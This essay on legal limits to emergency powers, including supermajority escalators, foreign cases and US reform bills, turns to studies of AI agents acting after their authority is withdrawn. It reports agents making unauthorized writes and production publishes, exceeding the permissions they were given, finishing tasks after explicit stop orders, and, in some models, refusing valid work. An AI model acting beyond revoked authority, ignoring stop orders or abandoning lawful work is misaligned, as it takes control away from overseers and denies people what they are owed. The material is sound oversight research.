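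It is also unclear whether a statute can require more than a majority vote to pass later laws. In the 1990s Ackerman campaigned against a House rule that required a 60 percent vote for tax increases. He argues that his own proposal is different because it limits the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. The Constitution permits suspension only in cases of rebellion or invasion, and a high threshold helps Congress keep to those cases, whereas Congress is supposed to use its taxing power regularly. This argument would be hard to extend to IEEPA, because regulating foreign commerce is also ordinary business for Congress. A rising threshold for sanctions would need a different legal defense or a constitutional amendment.

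### South Africa, Kenya and El Salvador

South Africa and Kenya avoid the repeal problem by putting their thresholds in their constitutions' bills of rights. South Africa's rule is in section 37 of its 1996 constitution, and Ackerman called it the first supermajoritarian escalator in the constitutional world. Kenya's is in article 58 of its 2010 constitution. El Salvador's threshold is high but does not rise. The shares in the table are of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

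| Country | Initial period | First extension | Later extensions | Longest extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 21 days | Majority | 60% | 3 months |
| Kenya | 14 days | Two-thirds | Three-quarters | 2 months |
| El Salvador, for suspending certain detainees' rights | 30 days, with a three-quarters vote | Three-quarters | Three-quarters | 30 days |

Ackerman noticed a weakness in the South African version. The African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without opposition votes. By 2020 it held 230 seats, ten short of the 60 percent threshold, and might have needed support from other parties.

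In March 2020 South Africa's government responded to COVID-19 by declaring a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act, an ordinary statute, rather than a state of emergency under section 37 of the constitution. A state of disaster lasts three months, after which a minister can extend it a month at a time by publishing a notice. Ministers banned the sale of alcohol and tobacco, closed businesses and confined people to their homes. They kept the state of disaster in force until April 2022, and the National Assembly never had to vote on an extension. The Freedom Front Plus, an opposition party, argued in court that the Act allowed something close to a state of emergency without the safeguards of section 37. The High Court in Pretoria rejected the challenge in July 2020.

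Kenya also acted without declaring an emergency. It imposed a night curfew in March 2020 under the Public Order Act and restricted movement under the Public Health Act. The curfew lasted until October 2021. Under article 58, an emergency of that length would have needed a two-thirds vote and then a three-quarters vote every two months.

Neither government necessarily chose its statute to avoid the thresholds. Disaster and public health laws were an obvious fit for an epidemic, and early on the South African government would probably have found the ten extra votes. Using ordinary law also benefited citizens, since a state of emergency would have let the government set aside some of their rights. Still, the two cases support the objection about other laws, because neither country had to use the rising threshold in its constitution during the largest emergency since adopting it. The cases therefore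 provide almost no evidence on whether rising thresholds end emergencies sooner.

El Salvador has repeatedly applied a high voting threshold to emergency powers. In late March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in three days, and the Legislative Assembly approved a state of exception at President Nayib Bukele's request. The constitution allows such a measure for 30 days and lets the Assembly renew it for another 30 if the circumstances continue. Suspending a detainee's right to a lawyer, or the 72-hour limit on police detention, requires the votes of three-quarters of the deputies. In the first vote, 67 of the 84 deputies voted in favor. By the end of 2025 the Assembly had renewed the measure more than forty times, and the police had arrested more than 80,000 people.

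Ackerman's schedule would have made little difference. With 67 of 84 votes, or 79.8 percent, the same coalition would have passed the first three steps and fallen one vote short of the fourth, about six months in. A government that popular could probably have found one more vote. In 2023 the Assembly cut its size to 60 seats and changed the formula for allocating them. At the 2024 election Bukele's party won about 71 percent of the vote and 54 seats, and with its allies it controlled 57, or 95 percent.

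Bukele's supporters can fairly say that the votes reflect public opinion, because killings fell steeply and the crackdown is popular. But a 95 percent vote in the Assembly exceeded even his party's support at the polls. It also barely reflects the interests of the innocent people among those arrested, who are too few and too unpopular to command a fifth of the legislature's votes. Ackerman expected released detainees to pressure their representatives, but in El Salvador many detainees stayed in prison for years without trial.

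Rogers and Bisarya, in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, warn against treating supermajorities as a proxy for consensus. They prefer to give the opposition ways to slow a government down without blocking it. In Sweden, as few as ten members of parliament can force a twelve-month pause on legislation that affects certain fundamental rights. The same right would give ten members a veto over emergency renewals, because even a short delay ends authority that is about to expire. A right to force a public debate before the deadline, or to see the government's records, would be safer.

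### American bills for expiry by default

Congress has considered a simpler reform several times. The ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019 would have ended any new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill had 18 Republican cosponsors in the Senate, and a committee approved it by voice vote that July, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*. The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most future emergencies under the bill, though they might be fewer or shorter. POGO lists later versions from the 2023–2024 Congress, which would also have required Congress to approve each yearly renewal.

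U.S. House bill H.R. 3908, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*, follows the same approach. A new emergency would last for 20 Senate session days and 20 House legislative days. If the House sits for 140 days in a year, that is about seven weeks, much longer than the week or two Ackerman would allow. Congress would then have to approve the emergency by joint resolution, and pass another each year to renew it. Senate debate would have a time limit, so a filibuster could not block the resolution and a simple majority would be enough every time.

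H.R. 3908 is stricter than the escalator in two respects. First, every emergency it covers would end after five years, no matter how many members wanted to keep it. Ackerman criticized this kind of fixed limit in Poland. Second, the bill would reverse some emergency actions. When an emergency ended, money that the government had moved but not yet committed would return to its original purpose, and contracts made under the emergency would terminate.

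The text has at least one drafting problem. Several provisions take effect from the enactment of the "Congressional Power of the Purse Act", which is the name of an earlier bill. Congress would need to fix this before anyone could program an AI agent to stop on the correct date.

Representative Steve Cohen introduced H.R. 3908 in June 2025, and it was referred to four House committees. The existing rules still applied in September 2026, when President Trump renewed the post-9/11 emergency by notice alone. Under the bill, he would have needed Congress's approval to renew it.

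Both the ARTICLE ONE Act and H.R. 3908 exempt emergencies that rely only on IEEPA and related sanctions laws. The Senate report on the 2019 bill explained that the president needed flexibility to use sanctions. At the time, the exemption would have covered all but three of the 34 emergencies in force. It would also cover most of today's emergencies, probably including those behind the Canada and Brazil tariffs. Congress could still end those emergencies only with the president's signature or by overriding a veto.

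## What AI agents do when permission is withdrawn during a task

When an emergency authority ends, some of the work under it will probably be half done. Suppose an AI agent has matched a list of names against bank records and prepared forty account freezes, and a court then strikes down the authority behind them. Nothing about the accounts has changed, and the bank's system will still accept the instructions. Whether the agent sends them depends on whether it learns of the ruling and how it responds.

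Nobody seems to have tested what AI agents do when a government's emergency powers are withdrawn during a task. The closest evidence comes from experiments on commercial software tasks, in which researchers gave an agent permission to make a change and withdrew that permission partway through.

### The main experiment

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on 18 tasks. Three were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other two were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In each task, the agent read records, prepared a change and wrote it to a service. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its attached conditions still held.

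After the agent's first preparation step or write returned, the experiment either withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on, such as the version of the record. Depending on the condition, the agent got no signal, got a factual notice of the change with the result of its preparation step, or had a status tool it could consult at any time. Each task ran with two different changes, for a total of 36 runs per model under each condition. A separate program checked the services' logs for whether each write had valid approval when it took effect.

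The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with a write it no longer had permission to make. Nothing in these runs would have blocked the write.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
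| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because a cybersecurity filter on Anthropic's API blocked many of its requests. The filter blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the runs Fable answered are not a fair sample of the 36.

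The agents could not detect many of the silent changes. In 22 of the 36 runs, the approval itself was withdrawn or the agent's branch of work was cancelled, and none of the agent's ordinary tools showed this. GPT completed 17 of those 22 tasks and Sonnet completed 21. These runs are therefore little evidence of whether the models would respect a revocation they knew about.

In the other 14 runs, the agent could have found the change by rereading the record. GPT still made the unauthorized write in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11, Gemma in 13, and Fable in 6 of the 11 it answered. The models' instructions made permission conditional, but in most of these runs they acted on what they had read earlier.

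The status tool helped more when the model used it consistently. GPT checked it after permission was withdrawn in nearly every run, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked in a third of its runs, and its unauthorized completions fell only from 30 to 22. A public register of emergency authorities currently in force would probably have the same weakness if agencies let each agent decide when to check it.

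Telling the agent that permission had been withdrawn worked much better, at least for the three commercial models. It worked less well for Qwen, partly because in 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions, the agent had sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive.

The samples are small. Each of the 18 tasks ran once per condition, and runs that share a task are not independent. Even if they were independent, GPT's true rate with no signal could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 82 percent. But the effect of the notice is too large to be due to chance. Santos-Grueiro compared runs that were identical up to the moment of the change, and among 34 such pairs for Sonnet, unauthorized completions fell from 29 to 0.

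The results are harder to apply to emergency work. The tasks were synthetic and short, with at most 16 requests to the model, whereas an agency might run an agent for months. The notices were also clearer than many legal events would be. A court might strike down part of an order or suspend its own ruling during an appeal, and the experiment didn't require agents to interpret anything like that. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and the newer models may behave differently.

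### Full marks for unauthorized work

An agency that judged its AI agents by how many cases they completed might never notice the problem. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a standard set of simulated customer service conversations: changing an address, processing a return and cancelling an order. He added a permission that the account holder could revoke, and revoked it just before the agent's first change to the database.

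GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma each ran the three tasks once under this condition. All 12 runs ended in unauthorized changes, and the benchmark's official scorer gave all of them full credit because it compares only the final state of the database with the expected one. When a model checked the permission and received a notice that the permission had been withdrawn, the model made no change.

A larger test also found that agents sometimes exceeded their permission while completing a task. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in several software setups, for 6,864 runs in all. They measured whether agents exceeded the permission they had from the start, for example by deleting emails when the user had asked only for suggestions. Agents did so in 19.2 percent of all runs and in almost exactly the same share of runs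 in which they completed the task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of any setup, at 10.5 percent.

On average, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) as at high (19.1 percent). Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't ask. This correlation may not be causal, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see. Zhang and colleagues did not withdraw permission during a task, so their results are about whether agents stay within the scope of an authority, rather than what they do when it lapses.

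### A coding task with a fallback

In Santos-Grueiro's coding study, agents fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and then published the result. They had approval to publish to production, the live version that users rely on. Their instructions included a command for checking that approval. If they lost production approval, they were supposed to publish to a staging area used for testing, which was approved separately.

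GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did four runs in which the approval silently disappeared after they had read it. The publishing service checked only the version of the code. In all 12 runs, the agent published to production without permission. The code was good and passed its tests.

In another 12 runs, the service also checked the approval and refused to publish. None of the agents had used the status command before trying to publish. After the refusal, they published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. When the agents could see the revocation, they chose staging in all 12 runs. Gemma and Qwen mostly ran out of steps or hit errors before publishing anything, so their runs are of little use here.

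Encouragingly, the agents accepted a refusal and took the permitted route, although their instructions had spelled that route out. In emergency work, the instructions might name a different statute as the fallback, and an agent would then carry on under that statute once the emergency lapsed. Cole feared that governments would do much the same under Ackerman's plan.

### Refusing valid work

An agent can also stop when it should continue. If an agent that pays out disaster relief halts whenever it doubts its authority, people go without money the law entitles them to.

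Santos-Grueiro tested this with 54 synthetic tasks. In each, the model saw the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort without being able to check again. Each task ran once with valid records and four times with something out of date.

| Model | Invalid records it acted on | Valid records it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
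| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |

GPT refused nearly all the invalid cases, but this means little because it also refused all the valid ones. Its stated reason was that someone should validate the record again, which the study did not allow. Qwen approved almost everything. Fable came closest to distinguishing valid records from invalid ones, though its provider refused many of its runs.

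The refusals seem to come largely from the setup. In the 18-task experiment, where agents could read records and use tools normally, GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 of their runs in which nothing changed. The name of the commit option, "safe_commit", may also have discouraged models from choosing it when they had any doubt. An agency could reasonably conclude that an agent needs a way to confirm that its authority is still in force, and that a warning system alone may cause it to abandon lawful work.

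### Other experiments on stopping

Nobody appears to have repeated the 18-task experiment, but three other studies from 2026 test parts of the same problem.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to run a routine health check on a server and, after the first or second command, ordered them to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, stopped in none of 40 runs. They never acknowledged the order when it appeared in a command's output. They always acknowledged it when it appeared as a message in the conversation, but they finished the job anyway and often mentioned the order only in the final summary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order appeared in a command's output.

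Those results look much worse than the results for notices in Santos-Grueiro's experiment. The age of the models may explain some of the difference, but Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs in a simpler version of the test. Another likely reason is that Santos-Grueiro's agents had a rule in their instructions about when permission ended, while Munirathinam's received an unexpected order that conflicted with their task. If so, an agency should tell an agent at the start what ends its authority, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

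Old orders can also mislead an agent long after they lapse. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied memory systems, the databases in which agents keep notes between tasks. Many of these systems keep outdated records but mark them as revoked. The researchers stored a revoked policy, such as a rule that one reviewer could approve a software release, alongside its replacement. In two of the systems they tested, one with its default filter switched off, a search returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first. The search results included the mark, but the agent received only the text of each policy, as is usual in such applications, so it could not tell which one was revoked.

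In 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43 percent, nine models took the action that only the revoked policy allowed. Adding an instruction to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37 percent, since the models still could not tell which policy was superseded. Filtering out revoked records lowered it to zero. An agency that keeps its old orders in case it needs them for a reversal should probably store them where its working agents will not retrieve them as current instructions.

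Another difficulty is that one action may rest on more than one authority. For *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built pairs of cases in which an agent started with the same permissions and then faced the same revocation. In one case the agent's permission depended entirely on the revoked grant, while in the other it had a second, independent grant and could continue.

Researchers tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 16 pairs of cases and counted a pair only if the model answered both cases correctly. With only a short extract from the history of grants of permission, each model got at most 2 pairs right. When the researchers also supplied a trusted, current decision on whether the action was allowed, each got 15 or 16 right.

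The two Iran emergencies could produce the same situation. If the 1979 emergency lapsed and the 1995 one did not, an agent keeping an Iranian account frozen would need to know which emergency the freeze depended on. Answering that legal question would mean working through many orders, and the experiment suggests that agents do much better when someone else gives them the answer.

### When the change comes after the agent's last look

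Better instructions and faster notices cannot help if the authority ends after the agent has made its last decision. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. The agent requests a write, a person approves it, and the framework carries it out without consulting the model again. In 23 runs, a relevant fact changed between approval and execution, and all 28 pending writes went through without valid authority. Only a check at the commit point, the last moment when a system can withhold an action, could have stopped them.

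An agent can invalidate its own permission. In one test, a person approved two changes to the same version of a record, and all five models bundled them. The first change created a new version, so the approval no longer covered the second, but LangChain applied both.

Similar failures have occurred in products people use. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent software OpenClaw. In 12 cases the software did something the user's approval had never covered, and in the other five an approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it. One of the OpenClaw flaws let an action already in the queue run after the operator had tightened the policy, much as a prepared account freeze might go out after a court had ruled against it.

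In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six common agent frameworks and found that pausing or cancelling a run does not always prevent its actions from taking effect. An operator may see that a run has stopped and learn later that one of its actions went through anyway.

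## How software can be made to stop when authority lapses

If an agency wants its systems to stop when authority lapses, the software around the agent has to block the agent's actions. The agency can't rely on the agent to notice the lapse, or on a stop button that leaves some actions running. Engineers know several ways to block the actions, but none covers every case.

Suppose a sanctions agency uses an AI agent to freeze bank accounts under an emergency order that expires at midnight. The agent prepares the freezes and puts them in a queue, and a simpler program sends them to the banks at 20 a minute. At midnight, 400 freezes are still waiting. The order is the only legal basis for 360 of them, but the agency also holds ordinary court warrants for the other 40. Unless something stops it, the program will empty the queue by 12:20 a.m. and the banks will carry out every freeze.

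### Leases

A lease is a permission that expires after a fixed time unless its issuer renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea as a way to keep copies of files consistent across a network. A workstation that fetched a file also got a guarantee, good for perhaps ten seconds, that nobody would change the file without its approval. If the workstation crashed, the file server could allow a pending change once the guarantee expired, without finding out what had happened to the workstation.

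The Andrew file system, an earlier design, relied on notices instead of leases. Its server notified workstations when a file changed, but if the connection failed, a workstation could go on using the old copy until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Under a lease, the workstation's permission to use the copy would have expired unless the server renewed it.

Short-lived credentials apply the same idea to permissions. A credential is the digital pass that a program presents to a service with each request. The issuing institution gives the program a credential that works for five minutes and keeps replacing it while the order is in force. When the order ends, the institution stops replacing it. The last credential expires within five minutes and the freezes stop, even if the network is down or everyone has forgotten that the program exists.

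A known deadline is easy to enforce, because the issuer can date every credential to expire by midnight. How long each credential lasts matters more when authority ends early. Suppose a court strikes down the order a week before it expires, just after the program has renewed a 24-hour credential. The program can keep freezing accounts for almost another day. At 20 accounts a minute, that is up to 28,800 accounts, compared with up to 100 under a five-minute credential.

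The drawback of a short lease is that the program must hear from the issuer every few minutes. If the issuer's server goes down for ten minutes, a program on a five-minute lease loses between five and ten minutes of lawful work, while one on a 24-hour lease would probably lose none. Stopping when the authority is uncertain is called failing closed, and carrying on is called failing open. A program on any lease eventually fails closed, and the length of the lease determines how long it can run without hearing from the issuer. A pause of a few minutes probably does little harm for a program that freezes accounts, although some owners may use the pause to move their money. An agency might reasonably choose a longer lease for a program that pays out disaster relief.

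Frequent renewal need not take much computing. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a ten-second lease cut file-checking traffic to a tenth of what checking every time required. The server's total load was within 5 percent of its load with leases that never expired, so longer leases would have reduced it only slightly. Those figures come from 1980s file servers, but leases reduce checking in other systems too, because one renewal covers every action until the next. At 20 freezes a minute, a five-minute lease needs one renewal per 100 freezes.

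Leases also depend on clocks. If the sending program's clock is two minutes slow, the program will treat a midnight credential as good until 12:02 and send 40 freezes too many. Gray and Cheriton have the holder stop a little early:

holder's term = max(0, issuer's term − delivery time − clock allowance)

If a lease lasts five minutes, delivery takes one second and the allowance for disagreement between clocks is two seconds, the program should stop after 297 seconds. This margin is too small if a clock is wrong by more than the allowance. The system is safer if the bank also checks the credential's end time against its own clock.

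Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that lease lengths chosen for people are too long for software. After a revocation, an agent can take unauthorized actions until its lease expires, so the maximum number is its speed multiplied by the length of the lease. With a minute left, a person making one request a second could make 60 more, while an agent making 100 a second could make 6,000. Parakhin would limit how many times a credential can be used instead of how long it lasts. A credential good for 50 actions allows at most 50 after a revocation, however fast the agent works. Ten agents with separate credentials could still take a total of 500.

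Parakhin's simulation produced exactly these numbers, with 6,000 unauthorized actions under a 60-second lease and 50 under a 50-use credential. Revoking the credential directly allowed 500, because the notice took five seconds to arrive. These results mostly repeat the arithmetic built into the simulation, so they provide little evidence of how a real system would behave. A limit on uses is also weak against a slow agent, which could save its last few freezes for months. The sending program could instead have a credential that ends after 50 freezes or five minutes, whichever comes first.

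### The check at the commit point

Even a short lease lets some freezes through after a sudden court ruling. To stop those, something has to check the authority at the commit point, which here is the moment when the bank's system records the freeze. Santos-Grueiro, whose experiments showed how often agents act on an approval they have lost, also built and tested such a check. Applied to a freeze, it has to establish that:

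- the order, or some other grant of authority, is still in force
- the facts behind the approval still hold, for example that the same person still owns the account
- the freeze is the one an official approved, for the same account and the same amount
- any step the approval was waiting for, such as a second signature, is complete

Before a program sends a freeze, it must find a single approval that is both still in force and based on the current version of the owner's file. Suppose an official approves a freeze based on version 7 of the file. The file changes, and a second official approves the freeze based on version 8 but later withdraws that approval. The only approval still in force is then the first, which was based on an outdated file. A program that checked separately for any approval in force and any approval based on the current file would find one of each and send a freeze that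 nobody had authorized.

The bank's system must also check that the order is in force and record the freeze in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise the program might find the order in force one second before it expires at midnight, and the bank might record the freeze one second after.

Santos-Grueiro tested this gap with one service that held an approval and another that held a record. After an agent had prepared a change to the record, the approval ended either before the last check or just after it. Five models ran each case three times, and the outcome was the same in all 15 runs of each case.

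| Safeguard | Approval ends early | Approval ends at the last moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unauthorized change | Unauthorized change |
| Check only that the record is unchanged | Unauthorized change | Unauthorized change |
| Reread the approval and the record before writing | Stopped | Unauthorized change |
| Single-use reservation | Stopped | Stopped |

A reservation is a permission for one exact change that expires within seconds. The approval service issues it, and the record service uses it up in the same operation that makes the change, so the two services don't have to lock their records together, which is hard to do. But a reservation is a very short lease, and if the approval ends after the service has issued one, the change can still go through. In the runs behind the table, the approval always ended before the service issued a reservation. For the midnight deadline, the approval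 service can refuse to issue reservations that run past midnight. After a surprise ruling, some freezes could still go out until the last reservations expired.

Very short reservations can expire before a program uses them. When 16 workers in one program each changed a different record, all of the changes went through with ten-second reservations. Almost none did with reservations of a tenth of a second, because the program typically took about a third of a second to use a reservation after receiving it. Running the workers as separate programs prevented most of these failures.

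In another test, three systems each held both the approvals and the records. Rechecking the record just before the change let through 9 of 12 unauthorized changes, and the full check at the commit point let through none. Only three of the nine got through because of timing. The other six involved forged or incomplete approvals and a cancelled branch of work, which a check of the record alone could not catch.

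In several of these studies, the zero result follows from the design, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The results for lawful work are more informative. When five models attempted 131 changes through the agent framework LangChain, the check allowed all 62 that had a current approval and refused the other 69. In the coding study, it allowed all 12 lawful publications by the three commercial models.

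The check can also stop lawful work if its conditions are too broad. Each time 16 changes to one record were attempted at once, only one succeeded, because it created a new version of the record and the other 15 had been approved for the old version. Similarly, if an agency tied 16 freezes to one version of a firm's file and updated the file after each freeze, only the first freeze would go through.

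The delay is small. A complete request, including the reservation, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and Santos-Grueiro's software added less than one millisecond compared with a simpler program enforcing the same policy. At 57 milliseconds each, 400 freezes sent one after another would take about 23 seconds. Khan's separate gate for agent frameworks added about one millisecond per change. It blocked all the late actions he had found in the six frameworks, provided that no action could reach the outside world by another route.

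A bigger obstacle is that the service carrying out the action has to support the check. GitHub, the code-hosting site, lets a program request that a code change be merged only if it is still the version a reviewer approved. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, found that the GitHub tool for AI agents that he tested had no such option, and in a controlled run it merged a different version. A bank's system may similarly have no way to accept a freeze "only if the order is still in force". The agency would then have to check the order itself before the freeze reached the bank, and a freeze that passed the check at 11:59 could still take effect after the order expired at midnight.

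### Work that outlives a credential

Suppose the agency revokes the sending program's credential exactly at midnight. Of the 400 freezes, 50 may already be with a contractor whose system has its own credential. Another 25 may be in the intake queue of a bank that checked the credential on arrival and won't check it again. A scheduled job may add more freezes at 6 a.m. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), likewise notes that delayed operations can outlast their approvals, and that an agent can continue a delegated task after the agent that delegated it has changed its plan.

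Santos-Grueiro reproduced the problem in Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs. He paused a request just after Kafka had authorized it and then deleted the permission. Every server in the test had applied the deletion, yet the paused request still went through when it resumed. NATS, another messaging system, can report that no messages are waiting while work it has already handed out can still produce new ones. Neither system was malfunctioning, but an operator could easily take their reports about permissions and queues to mean that the work had stopped.

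His fix for Kafka blocks new uses of the deleted permission and delays the confirmation until requests already under way have finished. In a test deployment, it worked for the type of request he studied without blocking unrelated ones. Late requests still go through, so for the agency the fix would make the report accurate but would not prevent the last few freezes.

### Retiring the root authority

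Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, designed a protocol that ends everything resting on one grant of authority, which they call the root. In the example, the root is the emergency order. The protocol works as follows:

1. **Retire the root.** A central ledger permanently marks the order as ended. From then on the issuer creates no new permissions under it and neither widens nor passes on old ones. The same entry fixes the list of systems that could still act on the order and of messages in transit between them.
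2. **Fence every point of effect.** Each system that can make a freeze final puts up a barrier, called a fence, and rejects any later freeze that relies on the old order.
3. **Account for work in transit.** Every handoff from one system to another has its own number, and each number needs exactly one recorded outcome. Either a named system accepted the work, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
4. **Report.** A separate program checks the evidence and reports that work under the order has stopped, that it has not stopped, or that the answer is unknown.

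The numbered handoffs are necessary because two systems can both be empty while a message travels between them. At 12:01 the agency's queue may have just sent its last freeze to the contractor, whose system has not yet received it. Both systems would then correctly report that they hold nothing.

The protocol never treats a long silence as proof that work has stopped. Zhu and Wang prove that for some systems "unknown" is the only safe answer. For example, if a bank gives the agency no way to see or block what is waiting in its system, the agency sees the same information whether or not a delayed freeze is waiting there. A program that reported "stopped" would sometimes be wrong and could not detect when.

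A gap remains between retiring the root and putting up the fences. Suppose the order ends at midnight, a bank accepts a freeze at 12:01, and its fence goes up at 12:02. The protocol records the freeze as accepted before the fence and, once it has the receipt for that freeze, can still report that work has stopped. But legally, the freeze came after the authority lapsed. With a known deadline, the agency can avoid this by having the banks put up their fences slightly early. After an unexpected ruling it can't, but the receipts would give it an exact list of the late freezes.

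Zhu and Wang's software produced the expected result in all 17 of their test cases. The main comparison used an action that a worker program had scheduled before anyone tried to stop it:

| Attempt to stop the action | Late action accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 of 2 runs |
| Retire the root, with no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Retire the root and put up a fence | 0 of 2 |
| The same, then restart the system | 0 of 1 |
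| The same, with a program that had opened the ledger before the change | 0 of 1 |

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. The researchers also altered 44 records and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally expose a change, and the checker still rejected all 44.

These tests show only that the software follows its design. They ran locally with dummy actions and involved no bank, cloud company or other outside service. Persuading hundreds of banks to install fences and issue receipts would probably be much harder than writing the software. Simpler controls also seem to be rare in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let people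 contest it afterwards.

Zhu and Wang state that their protocol does not undo anything. A freeze that a bank accepted before its fence went up stays in place.

### Freezes with a second legal basis

The agency has warrants for 40 of the 400 freezes, so blocking all 400 would stop some lawful ones. Suppose that for 30 of the 40, the warrant is enough by itself. For the other 10, the warrant covers only accounts listed in the emergency order, so it has no effect without the order. Zhu and Wang's protocol handles both cases by recording, for each piece of work, every combination of authorities that would be sufficient.

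| Freezes | Sufficient legal basis | After midnight |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | The order | Blocked |
| 30 | Either the order or the warrant | Can continue under the warrant |
| 10 | The order and the warrant together | Blocked |

Because the agent prepared the 30 freezes under the order, they continue only if the system moves each one to the warrant in a single recorded step, which Zhu and Wang call a rebind. During a rebind, the system checks that the warrant is still in force and authorizes that particular freeze, and it doesn't let the freeze expand. If the original freeze covered $10,000 in one account, the agency can't use the rebind to freeze the owner's other accounts. Changing a freeze's label from "order" to "warrant" without a rebind has no effect.

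The tests include one action with an alternative authority, which went through after a rebind, and one that needed two authorities, which failed when the program presented only one. Santos-Grueiro's check at the commit point is compatible with this approach because it accepts any one complete approval even if another has lapsed.

Someone has to enter the warrants in the system correctly, preferably before the emergency order lapses at midnight, because the models that Choi and colleagues tested did badly at working out such information on their own. The software also can't judge whether a warrant is independent of the emergency order. If the agency obtained the warrant with information gathered under the order, a court might have to decide whether it is still valid, and the system would keep treating it as valid until someone changed the record.

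### Restoring a backup

Suppose the agency's server crashes at 12:20 a.m. and the staff restore a backup from 11:30 p.m. The restored system contains a credential from before midnight, a record that the order is in force, and a queue that includes about 600 freezes the banks have already carried out.

This kind of failure is easy to produce. In tests reported in *ACRFence* (2026), an agent repeated an irreversible action in all 10 trials where it was restored to a saved state, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, warns that a recovery can resend a payment or bring back a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers include any way to roll an agent back, so researchers have had few chances to study the problem.

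An expiry date gives some protection when staff restore a backup, because a restored credential that ended at midnight is still expired at 12:20 a.m. Restoring a backup can, however, erase an early revocation. If a court struck down the order at 3 p.m. and staff restore a backup from noon, the restored files may have no record of the ruling, and the credential may not expire for hours.

A second paper, Zhu and Wang's *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), treats a restored agent as a new one, even if its code is identical to the old version. The restored agent gets a new number and must be authorized again, and it does not recover revoked permissions or allowances that the old version had used up. The records that enforce this are kept outside the agent, in a ledger that cannot be rolled back. An old copy that was offline when the authority ended can still start up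 and prepare freezes, but it fails the first time it tries to send one through a point where its authority is checked.

The agency therefore must not roll back the ledger, the fences or the list of used permissions when it restores the rest of the system. If the staff restored everything to its 11:30 state, every check would show the order as in force, and the program could send the freezes again.

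## Who decides that authority has lapsed

Leases, fences and ledgers all depend on somebody recording that the authority has ended. This is simple when an order expires at a set time, but officials, legislators and judges have sometimes disagreed for months about whether an emergency authority was still in force. In those cases, whether an AI agent stopped would have depended on whose judgment its software accepted.

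### Days that did not count

On February 1, 2025, Trump declared the emergencies behind his tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In March, the U.S. House of Representatives adopted *H. Res. 211* (2025), a rule for debating a government spending bill and two other measures. Under its last section, each day left in that year's session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the purposes of a resolution to end the emergencies. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) reported that this effectively curbed Democrats' ability to force a vote, since the committee's 15-day deadline could never run out.

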